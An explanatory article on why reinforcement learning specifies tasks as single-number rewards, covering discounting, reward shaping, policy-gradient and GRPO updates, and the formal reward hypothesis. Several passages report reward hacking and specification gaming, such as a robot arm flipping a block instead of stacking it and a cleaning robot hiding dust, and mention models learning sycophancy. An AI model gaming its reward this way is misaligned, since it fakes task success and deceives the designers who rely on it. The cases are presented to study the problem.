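# Scalar reward in reinforcement learning: why tasks are given as numbers, and why intended behaviour is hard to specify that way

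## What does a designer give to a reinforcement-learning system?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a computer system learns a task by trial and error. After each step, or at the end of an attempt, the system receives a number called the reward, and a learning algorithm adjusts the system so that actions followed by high reward become more likely. Nobody gives the system correct answers to copy, as people do in supervised learning, and often nobody knows what the correct answers are. Researchers use reinforcement learning to build game-playing programs, control robots and train the language models behind chatbots.

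The designer supplies an environment for the system to act in, a rule that assigns reward to events in that environment, and a setting for the weight of later rewards relative to earlier ones. The learning algorithm contains little information about the task, since the same algorithm can learn chess or Go.

### The learning loop

The system receives an observation and picks an action. The environment, meaning everything outside the system, changes in response. The system then receives a reward and a new observation, and the loop repeats, often millions of times. For a chess program, the observation is the board, the action is a legal move, and the environment includes the opponent and the rules. Each pass through the loop runs from one of the program's turns to its next.

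A state is everything about the present situation that affects what can happen next. An observation may leave out part of the state. A photograph of a chessboard doesn't show whether the king has already moved, which affects whether castling is legal. Murphy's survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives the example of a maze where the same view of a door could come from many places, each requiring a different turn. Designers usually deal with this by having the system keep some record of earlier observations.

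The policy is the system's rule for choosing an action in each state. It may pick one action or assign probabilities to several. Training changes the policy, which in most current systems is a neural network with adjustable numerical parameters.

"Reward" can mean either the reward function or the reward signal. The reward function is a rule, usually written in code, that takes in what happened and outputs a number. The reward signal is that number. In the standard setup, the learning algorithm receives the signal but not the function. If the code gives 1 for checkmate, the system receives a 1, with no indication of whether it was for the checkmate or for something else that happened on the same move.

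### Adding up the rewards

A chess program that grabbed the largest immediate reward on every move would never sacrifice a piece to win later. So the quantity to maximise is the return, the sum of rewards over time:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + ...

Here r₁ is the next reward, r₂ is the one after it, and γ (gamma) is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that gives later rewards less weight. When outcomes depend on chance, the system maximises the expected return, which is the average of the possible returns weighted by their probabilities.

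Suppose one course of action brings rewards of 2, 0 and 5, and another brings 3, 3 and 0. With γ = 0.9 the returns are

2 + 0.9 × 0 + 0.81 × 5 = 6.05

3 + 0.9 × 3 + 0.81 × 0 = 5.7

and the patient course wins. With γ = 0.5 the same rewards give 3.25 and 4.5, and the hasty course wins. The reward function is the same in both cases, but the best policy is different.

Designers discount future rewards for two reasons. The first is to keep the total finite. A reward of 1 at every step forever adds up to infinity without discounting, but to 10 with a discount factor γ of 0.9. The second is to favour reaching a reward sooner. In Murphy's example, with γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 if it arrives after 15 steps and 0.84 after 17, so the shorter route scores slightly better. Murphy also interprets 1 − γ as the probability that the interaction ends at each step. For a robot that acts ten times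 a second, γ = 0.95 then corresponds to a horizon of about two seconds, and a consequence ten seconds away keeps only about 0.6 percent of its weight.

Murphy notes that the designer chooses the discount factor γ as well as the reward function. He describes three squares in a column with an exit at each end, where reaching the bottom exit gives a reward of 1 and everything else gives 0. Suppose an agent starts in the middle square. With γ = 1, going straight down scores 1, and so does going up a square first, so hurrying doesn't increase the return. With γ = 0.9, going straight down scores 0.9 and the detour about 0.73. With γ = 0, both score 0 because neither reaches the exit on the very next step.

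### Sparse and dense rewards in chess

The obvious reward for chess is +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss, with zero for every move before the end. This reward is called sparse because it comes only on success or failure. A program that loses in forty moves receives thirty-nine zeros and a −1, with no indication of which move lost the game.

These three numbers can be enough. In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) used them to train DeepMind's program AlphaZero, which knew only the rules and began by playing randomly against itself. After four hours of training it outperformed Stockfish, then a world-champion chess engine, and the fully trained version did not lose a game in a 100-game match against Stockfish.

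Besides move probabilities, AlphaZero's network outputs a prediction of the game's final result from the current position. After each game, training moves the predictions for that game's positions toward the actual result. Positions that tend to come before losses end up with low predictions, and the program's search then steers away from them. AlphaZero therefore had a number for every position, but it learned that number from results, whereas Stockfish at the time used a formula of features that people had designed, including piece values, pawn structure and king safety. Learning to predict results took a lot of practice, and Silver and colleagues ran 5,000 specialised processors just to generate the games.

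Many projects cannot get a sparse reward to work. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a book that shares its short title with Murphy's survey, describes a two-player combat game with a reward of +1 for the winner and −1 for the loser. Standard algorithms could not learn to play well from this reward, so the designers added a dense reward, which is given at many intermediate steps. It was a weighted sum of damage dealt and damage taken, with a bonus for winning. They chose it so that the policy more likely to win would also earn more on average. They also note that a user can make the agent more or less aggressive by changing the weights. These two aims conflict slightly, because a weight that changes the style of play rewards something besides winning.

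In chess, a designer could keep the rewards of +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss, and add the points that beginners learn for each captured piece: 1 for a pawn, 3 for a knight or bishop, 5 for a rook and 9 for a queen. The system would then get feedback throughout the game, but it could get more reward for losing than for winning. Ignoring discounting, a game in which it captures only the queen and then gets checkmated scores 9 − 1 = 8, while a quick win with no captures scores 1.

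The natural repair is to shrink the points, say to a hundredth of their size. The opponent's pieces total 39 points at the start, so (leaving aside promoted pawns) captures can now add at most 0.39, and no loss can outscore a win. But the system maximises an average over many games, and there the trouble survives:

| Policy | Wins | Losses | Average points captured | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
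| Plays for the win | 60% | 40% | 10 | 0.20 + 0.10 = 0.30 |
| Plays for captures | 55% | 45% | 25 | 0.10 + 0.25 = 0.35 |

Adding rewards for intermediate steps, such as capturing pieces in a board game, is called reward shaping. In ordinary games, captures go along with winning because both players take pieces in order to win. But when an agent is also rewarded for captures, training can produce a policy that wins less often yet receives more total reward. Murphy gives the example of a football-playing agent that is rewarded for touching the ball and might learn to touch it over and over.

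A dense reward can be based on the likely result of the game rather than on a count of pieces. *VAM* (2026), a study of language models trained on chess, scores every move by having Stockfish estimate the chances of a win, a draw and a loss from the resulting position. The reward is the chance of a win plus half the chance of a draw. Because it relies on Stockfish's estimates, the reward is wrong when they are wrong.

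Even here, a small change to the reward can change which move scores higher. *VAM* also tries a reward equal to the chance of winning, with no credit for draws. A safe move might have a 40 percent chance of winning and a 60 percent chance of drawing, while a gamble has even chances of winning and losing. If a draw counts as half a win, the safe move scores 0.7 and the gamble 0.5. If only wins count, the safe move scores 0.4 and the gamble still scores 0.5, so the gamble is now preferred, although both formulas look like reasonable ways to write down "play well".

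### What the designer wants, what earns reward, what the system does

Even a plain win-draw-loss reward can leave out part of what designers want. *Self-Play Learning Without a Reward Metric* (2019) observes that AlphaZero has no incentive to win quickly or by a large margin, and that it often makes moves that look plainly poor to people once victory is certain. A win in 30 moves and a win in 130 both earn +1. This reward is adequate if the designers wanted only wins, but incomplete if they also wanted the program to finish a won game the way a strong human would.

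It is useful to distinguish the true objective, which is what the designer wants whether or not anyone has written it down, from the reward function and from the behaviour that training produces. A reward function that stands in for the true objective but captures it imperfectly is a proxy reward. Rudner and Toner (2021), in *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, draw the same distinctions under the names ideal, design and revealed specification. In their example, the ideal specification is that a robot should move a mug within a certain time without breaking it or anything else. The design specification might be a formula that encourages distance from other objects and penalises slowness and wrong placement. The revealed specification is what the robot then does with the mug.

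If the reward function doesn't match the true objective, a system can earn reward without doing the intended task, which researchers call reward hacking. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes a robot arm that was meant to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. The reward depended on the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm flipped the red block over, which put that face on top, and collected the reward without stacking anything.

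Problems can also arise in training, after the reward function has been specified. Sometimes the system fails to learn, as in the combat game with its sparse reward. It can also learn to pursue the wrong goal competently, which DeepMind (2022) calls goal misgeneralisation. The system's skills carry over to new situations but its goal does not carry over as intended, and this can happen even when the specification was correct. For example, a chess program might be trained on rewards of +1, 0 and −1 against weak opponents who nearly always lose soon after losing their queen. Training could produce a policy that is skilled at capturing queens and keeps trying to capture them even when a stronger opponent offers the queen as bait.

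That program behaves just like one trained on points for captures, but the two need different fixes. Removing the points would help the program rewarded for captures. The queen-hunting program already has no such points in its reward function, and probably needs better opponents in training.

Scoring the unwanted behaviour with the reward function shows roughly whether the reward function or the learning is at fault. The flipped Lego block scores high, so the reward function is at fault. The queen-hunter takes the bait, loses and scores −1, so the reward function is fine and the learning went wrong. One system can have both faults, and the check is only useful once somebody has noticed the behaviour. Krakovna and colleagues add that whether a behaviour counts as a failure depends on the purpose. The flipped block is a success for someone testing whether a learning algorithm can find high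 reward, but useless to someone who wants stacked blocks.

### People choose the reward, and the environment too

A person has normally written or chosen the rule that produces the reward, although diagrams of the learning loop usually show reward coming from the environment. *ChessArena* (2025), another project that trains language models on chess, uses a typical hand-written rule. It gives a point for answering in the required format, a point for a legal move and a point for a move among Stockfish's top choices, then adds them up using weights that the designers set. A legal blunder in the right format therefore earns some reward, and the amount depends on the weights.

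Sometimes the designer uses another model to compute the reward. *Can Large Language Models Develop Strategic Reasoning?* (2025) compares a reward of 1 for matching the best chess move, and 0 otherwise, with a reward from a neural network that estimates the chance of winning after each move. People chose the network and the Stockfish-annotated positions used to train it, but they did not write its scores by hand.

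The reward function is also only part of the task specification. Krakovna and colleagues include the training environment and any auxiliary rewards. They cite a simulated robot that was supposed to learn to walk but instead hooked its legs together and slid along the ground. On their account, the task was misspecified because the designer had made a wrong assumption about the simulator's physics. Rudner and Toner mention a noughts-and-crosses program that evolved to win by making moves that crashed its opponent's software. Winning was a sensible objective, but the environment allowed a way to win that nobody had thought of as part of the game.

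Smaller design choices also affect the task. *VAM* has its models write chess moves in a notation that gives only the squares a piece leaves and reaches. The usual notation adds a mark when a move gives check or checkmate, and the designers did not want these marks to serve as tactical hints. Using the usual notation would have made the task a little easier, even with the same reward function.

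## Why is the task reduced to a single number?

In *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook on reinforcement learning, rewards are "always single numbers", while states and actions can be as complicated as the designer likes and are often lists. One example is a system that runs a bioreactor, a vat in which bacteria make a useful chemical. The state is a list of sensor readings and the ingredients in the vat, and each action is a target temperature and a stirring rate. The reward is just the rate at which the vat produces the chemical.

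A scalar is a single number. There are three usual reasons for using scalar rewards, each true up to a point: they put all outcomes in order, a program can calculate them with little computing power, and one algorithm can then learn many different tasks.

### Order, cost and generality

A scalar reward makes any two outcomes comparable, because two numbers are either equal or one is larger. The textbook describes a robot that collects empty drink cans. It gets +1 for each can and −3 whenever its battery runs flat and someone has to rescue it. If we ignore discounting, four extra cans outweigh one extra rescue, but two don't. The reward function fixes this trade-off even if the designer never thought about it, and the trade-off may be wrong.

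A ranking without numbers is not enough because outcomes depend on chance. Ranking a win above a draw and a draw above a loss doesn't determine whether a guaranteed draw is better than an even chance of winning or losing. With numbers, the algorithm can calculate the average for each option and compare them.

The second reason is that training often needs more feedback than people can practically give. In *GDPO*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) trained language models on maths problems for 500 steps in batches of 512, which comes to at least 256,000 answers. A program checked each final answer against the known one. Leike, Krueger and colleagues point out in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) that a system can take weeks of real time to learn a single Atari game, so it is rarely practical for a person to give feedback on every interaction.

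This is an argument for automatic grading rather than specifically for a single number, since a program could output ten numbers almost as easily as one. It also applies only where a program can do the grading. Leike and colleagues note that real-world tasks such as answering emails or running a business don't come with a reward function. They propose training a reward model, a network that predicts how people would rate a behaviour, so that a limited number of human judgements can supply reward for many more trials.

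The third reason is generality. Sutton and Barto propose that any problem of learning to reach a goal can be reduced to three signals, which represent actions, states and rewards. A designer can reward a walking robot in proportion to its forward motion, or give a robot in a maze −1 for every step until it gets out, and use the same learning algorithm for both. The idea that every goal fits this form is known as the reward hypothesis. Sutton and Barto caution that the framework may not usefully represent every such problem. They also describe choosing how to represent states and actions as "more art than science", so switching to a new task usually takes more than a new reward function.

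### How the number changes the policy

There is also a more mechanical reason for the scalar, which is that the learning algorithm multiplies by it. In policy-gradient methods, one of the main families of reinforcement-learning algorithms, the update to the policy is proportional to

E[∇log π(a|s) · (G − b)]

The symbols mean the following:

- π(a|s) is the probability that the policy picks action a in state s.
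- ∇log π(a|s) is a list with one entry for each adjustable parameter in the policy. It gives the direction in which to shift the parameters to make action a more likely.
- G is the return that followed the action.
- b is the baseline, a typical return to compare G with.
- E means the average over the states and actions that come up when the system follows its current policy.

The algorithm multiplies this average by a small number called the learning rate and adds the result to the parameters.

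Suppose the can-collecting robot has a full battery and can either search for cans or wait for people to bring them. Its policy has a single parameter θ, and the robot searches with probability p = 1/(1 + e^−θ). The gradient ∇log π is 1 − p for searching and −p for waiting. At θ = 0, p is 0.5, so these gradients are +0.5 and −0.5. Suppose also that searching brings a return of 8, waiting brings a return of 4, and the baseline is 6.

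| Action | Probability | ∇log π | G − b | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search | 0.5 | +0.5 | +2 | +1 |
| Wait | 0.5 | −0.5 | −2 | +1 |

The average product is +1. With a learning rate of 0.4, θ goes from 0 to 0.4 and the probability of searching rises from 50 to 60 percent. A second update with the same returns raises that probability to 69 percent.

Without the baseline, the products would be +4 and −2, which still average to +1. But real training relies on samples, and a robot that happened to wait on its first trial would get an update of −2, making waiting more likely just because its reward of 4 is positive. With the baseline, the same trial gives +1 and makes searching more likely. Subtracting b leaves the average unchanged as long as b doesn't depend on the action, and a well-chosen b makes individual samples much less noisy.

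### Why a sentence or a list cannot take the place of G

In the update, G − b determines whether an action becomes more or less likely, and by how much. The sentence "you found plenty of cans but were careless with the battery" has no sign or size, so the algorithm cannot multiply by it. A person or program would first have to turn it into a number.

Murphy's survey *Reinforcement Learning* describes reward models that write out their reasoning before giving a score. For example, one might write that a response is helpful but gets a fact wrong, so the reward is 0.3. The reinforcement-learning update uses only the 0.3. A language model can also use the text, and Murphy mentions a method that rewrites prompts in response to such comments without changing the parameters of the model that reads them.

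A list of numbers is more useful than a sentence, but the scores can conflict. Suppose the robot gets one score for cans and another for the charge left in its battery. Searching scores 8 for cans and 1 for charge, while waiting scores 4 and 5. The update to θ is +1 using only the can scores and −1 using only the charge scores. The robot has only one θ, so there must be some way to decide between the two updates.

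Adding the two scores without weights still makes the decision, because it treats a unit of charge as worth exactly one can. Both actions then total 9, and the policy doesn't change. Searching wins by 8.5 to 6.5 if charge counts half as much, and waiting wins by 14 to 10 if it counts double. Some algorithms postpone the decision by producing a range of policies with different trade-offs, but somebody still has to choose one.

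### Scoring a language model's answers

The same update trains language models. The state is the prompt, the action is the whole answer, and the reward usually comes at the end, when a grader scores the answer. The algorithm also needs a baseline. One option is to train a second network to predict the return, but Murphy notes that this roughly doubles the time and memory needed, a serious problem for large models.

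Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) has the model answer the same problem several times, often about eight, and uses the average score as the baseline. It subtracts this baseline from each answer's score and divides by the standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the scores are. The result, called the advantage, replaces G − b. The Chinese company DeepSeek used GRPO to train DeepSeek-R1-Zero, released in January 2025, on maths and coding problems with known answers.

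Suppose two of eight answers are correct and score 1, while the other six score 0. The average is 0.25 and the sample standard deviation is about 0.46. Each correct answer gets an advantage of about +1.62 and each wrong one about −0.54, so training makes the correct answers more likely. If all eight are correct or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem.

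GRPO gives the same advantage to every token (a word or piece of a word) in an answer. If a correct answer contains a mistaken step that the model later fixes, the update makes that step more likely along with the rest of the answer. These errors tend to even out over many answers, since mistaken steps lead to wrong answers more often than sound steps do, but they slow learning.

GRPO also takes one score per answer. *Decomposer* (2026), a project that trains models to turn music into computer programs, explains that the straightforward way to handle several scores is to multiply each by a weight and add the results before passing the total to GRPO.

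### What people can read from a score

A scalar reward is useful to researchers as well as to the algorithm. Researchers can plot the average reward during training as a learning curve to see whether the system is improving. They can also compare two algorithms on the same task.

Atari's home video games, most of them from the late 1970s and 1980s, became a standard test for this reason. People had already designed them to be challenging, and each came with a score. Leike and colleagues say that games make useful benchmarks because progress is easy to measure, so researchers can test which changes to an algorithm work best. Without a shared score, each research group would have had to argue that its system played well.

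Comparing scores across games takes more care, because a point in one game means something different from a point in another. Researchers often rescale the scores, for instance so that random play counts as 0 and a human tester as 100. Even then, one extreme score can distort the average. If a system scores 20, 40, 60, 80, 100, 120, 140 and 2,000 on eight games, its average is 320, although it beats the human on only three of them. Murphy repeats a recommendation to use the interquartile mean, which drops the top and bottom quarters of the scores and averages the rest. Here that gives 90, which describes how the system plays much better.

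It is harder to tell from a score why it went up. Murphy trained a small language model to guess a secret number from 1 to 10 in at most four turns. A correct guess earned 1, and a near miss earned partial credit if the model ran out of turns. Over 20 training steps the average reward rose from 0.8 to 1.0. Training doesn't seem to have taught the model the best strategy, which is to keep halving the range, because the number of turns stayed at about three throughout. Murphy's explanation is that the model could already use this strategy before training. Its answers did get shorter, from about 900 tokens per turn to about 500.

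The starting average of 0.8 is ambiguous too. The model may have won four games in five and scored nothing in the fifth, or it may have missed by about two in every game. These problems would need different fixes, and nobody could tell them apart without looking at the games.

A score can also stay high while the behaviour gets worse. In one run, Liu and colleagues gave a point to any answer of at most 4,000 tokens. With GRPO, the average length score was nearly perfect throughout, but after about 400 steps the longest answers in each batch began to grow sharply. They noticed this because they had plotted maximum length separately.

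### What a total leaves out

When a designer adds several scores together, the total doesn't show which of them was high or low. Liu and colleagues demonstrate this with two answers, each of which can earn one point for correctness and one for format. If the first answer earns 0 and the second earns 1, GRPO gives them advantages of −0.71 and +0.71. The advantages are the same if the second answer earns 2, so it gets no more credit for meeting both criteria than for meeting one.

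*BalCapRL* (2026), a study of image captioning, proves more generally that GRPO cannot distinguish two sets of scores with the same weighted total. *Question-Specific Knowledge Graphs for Efficient Visual Reasoning* (2026) warns that the reward with the largest scale can dominate the sum. In one of Liu and colleagues' tasks, correctness ran from −3 to 3 and format from 0 to 1, so in a simple sum correctness had six times the range of format.

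Their remedy, GDPO, compares each score with its own group average before adding anything up. In the two-answer example, the better answer now gets +0.71 for one point and +1.41 for two. They tested the method on AIME, a difficult maths competition, using a small DeepSeek model and rewarding both correctness and brevity:

| Training | Correct answers | Answers over the length limit |
|---|---|---|
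| None | 29.8% | 91.5% |
| GRPO | 23.1% | 10.8% |
| GDPO | 29.4% | 6.5% |

So the lost information mattered, at least for this model. On larger models the gap in accuracy was smaller, and GRPO did slightly better on a few of the tests. GDPO also still reduces the rewards for each answer to one number. *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* (2026) objects that this still weights the rewards implicitly, and that conflicting preferences can still interfere with each other. The experiments are therefore good evidence against adding scores up too early, but they don't show that it is wrong to train on a scalar.

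Liu and colleagues also found that weights can be a poor way to express priorities. Using a larger DeepSeek model, they cut the weight on length from 1 to 0.75 and then to 0.5 to make correctness matter more. The share of AIME answers over the length limit barely changed, apparently because keeping answers short is much easier to learn than getting them right. Giving credit for length only when the answer was correct worked better. With GDPO, this raised accuracy from 53.1 to 57.7 percent, while the share of answers over the limit rose from 0.2 to 12.3 percent.

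People whose ratings are used to train a language model may mark an answer down because it is false, slow, badly formatted or socially awkward, or because it expresses uncertainty. In *Semantic Reward Collapse and the Preservation of Epistemic Integrity*, Parris (2026) argues that training compresses all of these reasons into one signal, so the model may become smoother and more confident when it should have become more accurate. He proposes keeping four separate scores, with one reserved for honest expressions of uncertainty.

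There isn't much evidence for this yet. Parris reports no experiments and says he does not test his predictions. He cites earlier work that found that AI assistants tend to agree with their users, and that the human ratings used in training partly favour this. But a simpler explanation fits those findings equally well. If raters prefer agreement, a model trained on their ratings will learn to agree, however many scores they give. Parris also gives no rule for turning four scores into one update, and the robot with a single θ shows why he would need one.

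A scalar can treat a false answer and an admission of ignorance differently. Suppose a correct answer earns 1, and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn 0. Guessing then has the higher expected reward whenever there is any chance of being right. If a wrong answer earns -1 instead, guessing is better only when the chance of being right is above 50 percent. The problem Parris describes could therefore come from badly chosen values, and better values might fix it without giving up the single number. His point about diagnosis is stronger, because someone who has only the total cannot tell which complaint lowered it.

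### Rewarding what, not how

Sutton and Barto advise designers to use the reward to communicate "what you want achieved, not how you want it achieved". They too use the example of chess, where rewarding a program for captures can lead it to pursue captures instead of winning.

Arthur Samuel's draughts program of the 1950s shows the risk. It learned to increase its advantage in pieces, which in draughts is closely correlated with winning, but it had no reward for winning itself. Samuel reported that long stretches of self-play sometimes made the program worse, and that he had to reset its largest adjustable weight to get it improving again. This may have happened because its evaluations of different positions had come to agree with each other but had little to do with who would win.

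It is not always clear whether part of a reward describes the goal or a method of reaching it. Sutton and Barto also describe a robot arm that gets +1 for each object it moves and a small penalty for jerky motion. The penalty is part of the goal if the designer wants smooth motion regardless of how many objects the arm moves, perhaps because jerks wear out the motors. If smoothness matters only as a way to move more objects, the penalty prescribes a method, and it could rule out a faster technique that happens to be jerky.

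Designers mostly depart from the advice because an agent rewarded only for success may never receive a reward. If every attempt scores 0, the average is also 0, so G − b is zero and the update changes nothing. A language model that solves a problem 1 percent of the time will fail all eight attempts in about 92 percent of groups, and it learns nothing from those groups. Points for partial progress can make the scores within a group differ, which gives the algorithm something to learn from.

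A designer can add such points without changing which policy is best. The designer gives each state s a score Φ(s), called its potential, and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward whenever the system moves from s to s′. The system gains when it reaches a more promising state and loses that gain when it leaves. David Abel and Michael Herrmann's lecture *Reinforcement Learning* (2025) presents a theorem, proved by Ng, Harada and Russell in 1999, that additions of this form leave the best policy unchanged and that no other form guarantees this.

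In chess, the potential could be a hundredth of the points captured so far, dropping to zero when the game ends. With γ = 1, taking a queen immediately adds 0.09, and the last move subtracts everything the captures added. In the earlier comparison, the policy that plays for the win scored 0.30 and the one that plays for captures scored 0.35. With this change they score 0.20 and 0.10, so the policy that wins more often scores higher again.

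Murphy adds that in small problems, where the system can store a separate value for each state, this is equivalent to using the potential as the system's first estimate of how good each state is. Experience can then correct the designer's hint about method. However, the guarantee covers only the best possible policy. A misleading potential can still slow learning, and a system with limited training time may never overcome its effect.

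## Can every goal be written as a scalar reward?

The reward hypothesis, which Richard Sutton put forward in 2004, is that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" amounts to maximising the expected sum of a scalar reward. This claim goes further than the engineering reasons for using a single number, which would hold even if some goals couldn't be written that way. Reward here doesn't mean pleasure. Taha's *Unraveling the reward hypothesis*, which reports a 2023 discussion between Sutton and the philosopher Julia Haas, gives the example of an athlete who trains through pain to reach a goal.

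*Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton, 2021) proposes a hypothesis about where intelligence comes from, which is a different claim from the reward hypothesis despite the similar name. It suggests that the pursuit of one simple reward might produce many abilities. For example, a squirrel that acts to minimise hunger has to recognise good nuts, remember where it buried them and mislead thieves. The paper also points out that AlphaZero discovered new openings in Go while learning only from wins and losses.

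Either claim could be true without the other. A squirrel could become clever by pursuing food even if nobody could write justice as a reward function. And even if every goal could be written as a reward function, learning algorithms might be too weak to produce intelligence by pursuing reward.

### Which preferences fit

*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023) works out exactly which goals the reward hypothesis covers. It defines a goal as a set of preferences between histories, where a history is the sequence of everything an agent observes and does. These preferences must also cover gambles, such as an even chance of one history or another. A reward function captures the goal if it ranks policies in the same order as the preferences.

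Four of their five conditions come from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who used them in the 1940s in their theory of choice under uncertainty:

- Completeness: for any two options, the person prefers one or finds them equally good. Someone who is equally happy with an apple and a banana satisfies this. Someone who has no view about how they compare doesn't.
- Transitivity: someone who prefers the train to the bus, and the bus to the car, also prefers the train to the car.
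- Independence: suppose someone prefers an apple to a banana. One coin pays an apple on heads, another pays a banana on heads, and both pay chocolate on tails. If the coins have the same chance of heads, the person prefers the apple coin, whatever that chance is.
- Continuity: suppose someone prefers café coffee to instant coffee, and prefers either to a road accident. Then there is some chance of an accident at which crossing the road to the café is exactly as good as staying in with the instant.

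Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that a person whose preferences meet these conditions ranks gambles by the expected value of some utility function u, which gives each outcome a number. In reinforcement learning the outcomes are histories. A designer could then reward each step with the utility it adds:

r(t; h) = u(h·t) − u(h)

Here h is the history so far, t is the latest step (an observation and an action), and h·t is the history followed by t. The rewards over a whole history add up to its utility. But the reward for a step depends on everything that came before it, whereas reinforcement learning normally uses a Markov reward, which depends only on the latest step. Bowling and colleagues had to add a fifth condition to guarantee a Markov reward.

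### Temporal γ-indifference

The fifth condition, temporal γ-indifference, concerns two histories that begin with the same step. Write t·A for step t followed by history A. Putting t in front of both A and B must multiply the strength of the preference between them by a number γ(t) between 0 and 1:

u(t·A) − u(t·B) = γ(t) × [u(A) − u(B)]

The number may depend on t, but not on A or B. A shared first step can therefore weaken or erase a preference, but can't reverse it.

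Bowling and colleagues state the condition as indifference between two gambles, without mentioning utility. Suppose γ(t) is 1, and a coin toss decides whether someone gets a good dinner or a dull one. One of the dinners comes after an hour on a train, and the condition means that the person doesn't mind which one. If γ(t) is less than 1, the gambles have uneven odds. With γ(t) = 0.5, a two-thirds chance of t·A and a one-third chance of B is as good as a two-thirds chance of t·B and a one-third chance of A.

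Their Markov reward theorem is that preferences satisfy all five conditions if and only if some Markov reward r and discount γ reproduce them, with

u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h)

The derivation is short. Give the empty history a utility of 0, and let r(t) be the utility of step t on its own. Now take B to be the empty history in the earlier equation. It becomes u(t·A) − r(t) = γ(t)u(A), which rearranges to the result. Applying the rule three times gives

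u = r(t₁) + γ(t₁)r(t₂) + γ(t₁)γ(t₂)r(t₃)

When γ is constant, this is the usual discounted return. Bowling and colleagues have also published the theorem in Lean 4, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof.

In this theorem the discount, γ, comes from the preferences, so the designer can't choose it separately. If experiencing a step once is worth 4 and experiencing it twice is worth 7, then 7 = 4 + γ × 4, and γ is 0.75. The preferences also fix the rewards, apart from their scale. Doubling every reward doesn't change the goal, but adding 1 to every reward can, as in chess, where it would favour long games.

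### The agent's goal or the designer's

Bowling and colleagues distinguish an agent's own goals from its designer's goals. If the goal is the agent's own, the agent must be able to calculate the reward from what it observes. A cleaning robot might calculate its reward from the dust visible to its camera, and it would then get the same reward for sweeping dust under the rug as for removing it.

If the goal is the designer's, the reward can depend on things the robot never observes, because the designer can look under the rug and send the robot a number. The five conditions then apply to the designer's preferences over what the designer observes. The robot may receive different rewards for two situations that look the same to it, which makes the task harder to learn.

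So whether a reward is Markov depends on whose observations we mean and how much they contain. A designer who keeps a log of the robot's earlier actions can treat the log as part of the latest observation.

### Goals that break the conditions

Some values may not be comparable at all, which would violate completeness. Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024), in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, draw on the philosopher Ruth Chang and give the examples of happiness and justice, or a walk on the beach and a breakfast. Slightly improving one option can help distinguish incomparability from indifference. If the walk and the breakfast were exactly equal in value, better coffee with the breakfast would settle the choice, but often it doesn't. A reward function still has to give each option a number, so the designer makes a comparison that the person never made.

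Giving safety absolute priority over speed violates continuity. Suppose a taxi company prefers a fast, safe trip to a slow, safe one, but won't accept any extra chance of a crash to save time. Then no gamble between a fast trip and a crash is exactly as good as the slow trip, because any chance of a crash makes the gamble worse and no chance of a crash makes it better. A reward function can only approximate this preference. With −1 for each minute and −10,000 for a crash, the taxi will accept an extra crash risk of 1 in 10,000 to save two minutes. A larger penalty lowers the risk it accepts but never brings it to zero.

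Probably no one wants safety to have absolute priority, since the taxi would then never leave the garage. And if the taxi has only a few routes to choose from, a scalar reward with a large enough penalty for accidents will rank them correctly.

Aversion to risk can violate independence. In a puzzle devised by the economist Maurice Allais, many people prefer a certain $1 million to a gamble with an 89 percent chance of $1 million, a 10 percent chance of $5 million and a 1 percent chance of nothing. Many of the same people prefer a 10 percent chance of $5 million to an 11 percent chance of $1 million. In both cases, the choice is whether to swap an 11 percent chance of $1 million for a 10 percent chance of $5 million. The remaining 89 percent pays $1 million in the first case and nothing in the second, whichever option they pick. Under independence this shared part shouldn't matter, so no utility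 function fits both choices.

Goals that depend on order violate temporal γ-indifference. Someone who likes variety prefers meat tonight if they had fish yesterday, and fish tonight if they had meat yesterday. Whichever they would prefer without that history, having eaten it yesterday reverses the preference.

Serving people with different levels of patience has the same effect. Suppose a robot can do something worth 10 to Ann or something worth 8 to Ben, and should maximise the sum of their discounted benefits. Ann's discount factor is 0.5 and Ben's is 0.9. If the robot acts now, helping Ann is better, by 10 to 8. If both options come one step later, helping Ben is better, by 7.2 to 5. *Multi-Objective Agency Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* proves more generally that a Markov reward can't combine objectives when their discount factors may differ.

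### Different actions in two states

Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) give a small example of an order-dependent task in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*. A designer, Alice, must convey a task to a learning agent, Bob, through a Markov reward. Bob moves between two states and can take action 1 or action 2 in each. Alice wants him to take different actions in the two states, but she doesn't mind which action he takes in which state.

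Suppose the actions have no effect on how Bob moves. Bob then visits each state equally often under every policy, and the expected return splits into a part from each state:

V = f₁(action in the first state) + f₂(action in the second state)

Write V(1,2) for the value of taking action 1 in the first state and action 2 in the second. Then

V(1,2) + V(2,1) = f₁(1) + f₂(2) + f₁(2) + f₂(1) = V(1,1) + V(2,2)

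If Alice makes both mixed policies worth v, the two matching policies add up to 2v, so at least one of them is worth v or more. For example, let f₁ be 3 for action 1 and 1 for action 2, and let f₂ be 4 for action 1 and 2 for action 2. The mixed policies are worth 5 each, but always taking action 1 is worth 7, so the highest-valued policy is one that Alice rejects.

Letting the mixed policies have different values doesn't help. If both were better than both matching policies, their sum would be larger, which the equation rules out. When actions affect how Bob moves, the value no longer splits in this way, but Abel and colleagues show that no reward can express the task under any movement rule or discount factor. The same problem arises when a robot on a grid should always move in the same direction, whichever direction that is.

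A slightly different task is easy to express as a reward. If Alice wants Bob to take action 1 in at least one of the two states, and he visits both equally often, she can give 1 for action 1 and 0 for action 2. The four policies then score in the ratio 2:1:1:0, with the only unacceptable one last. This works only if Alice doesn't need the three acceptable policies to be equally good.

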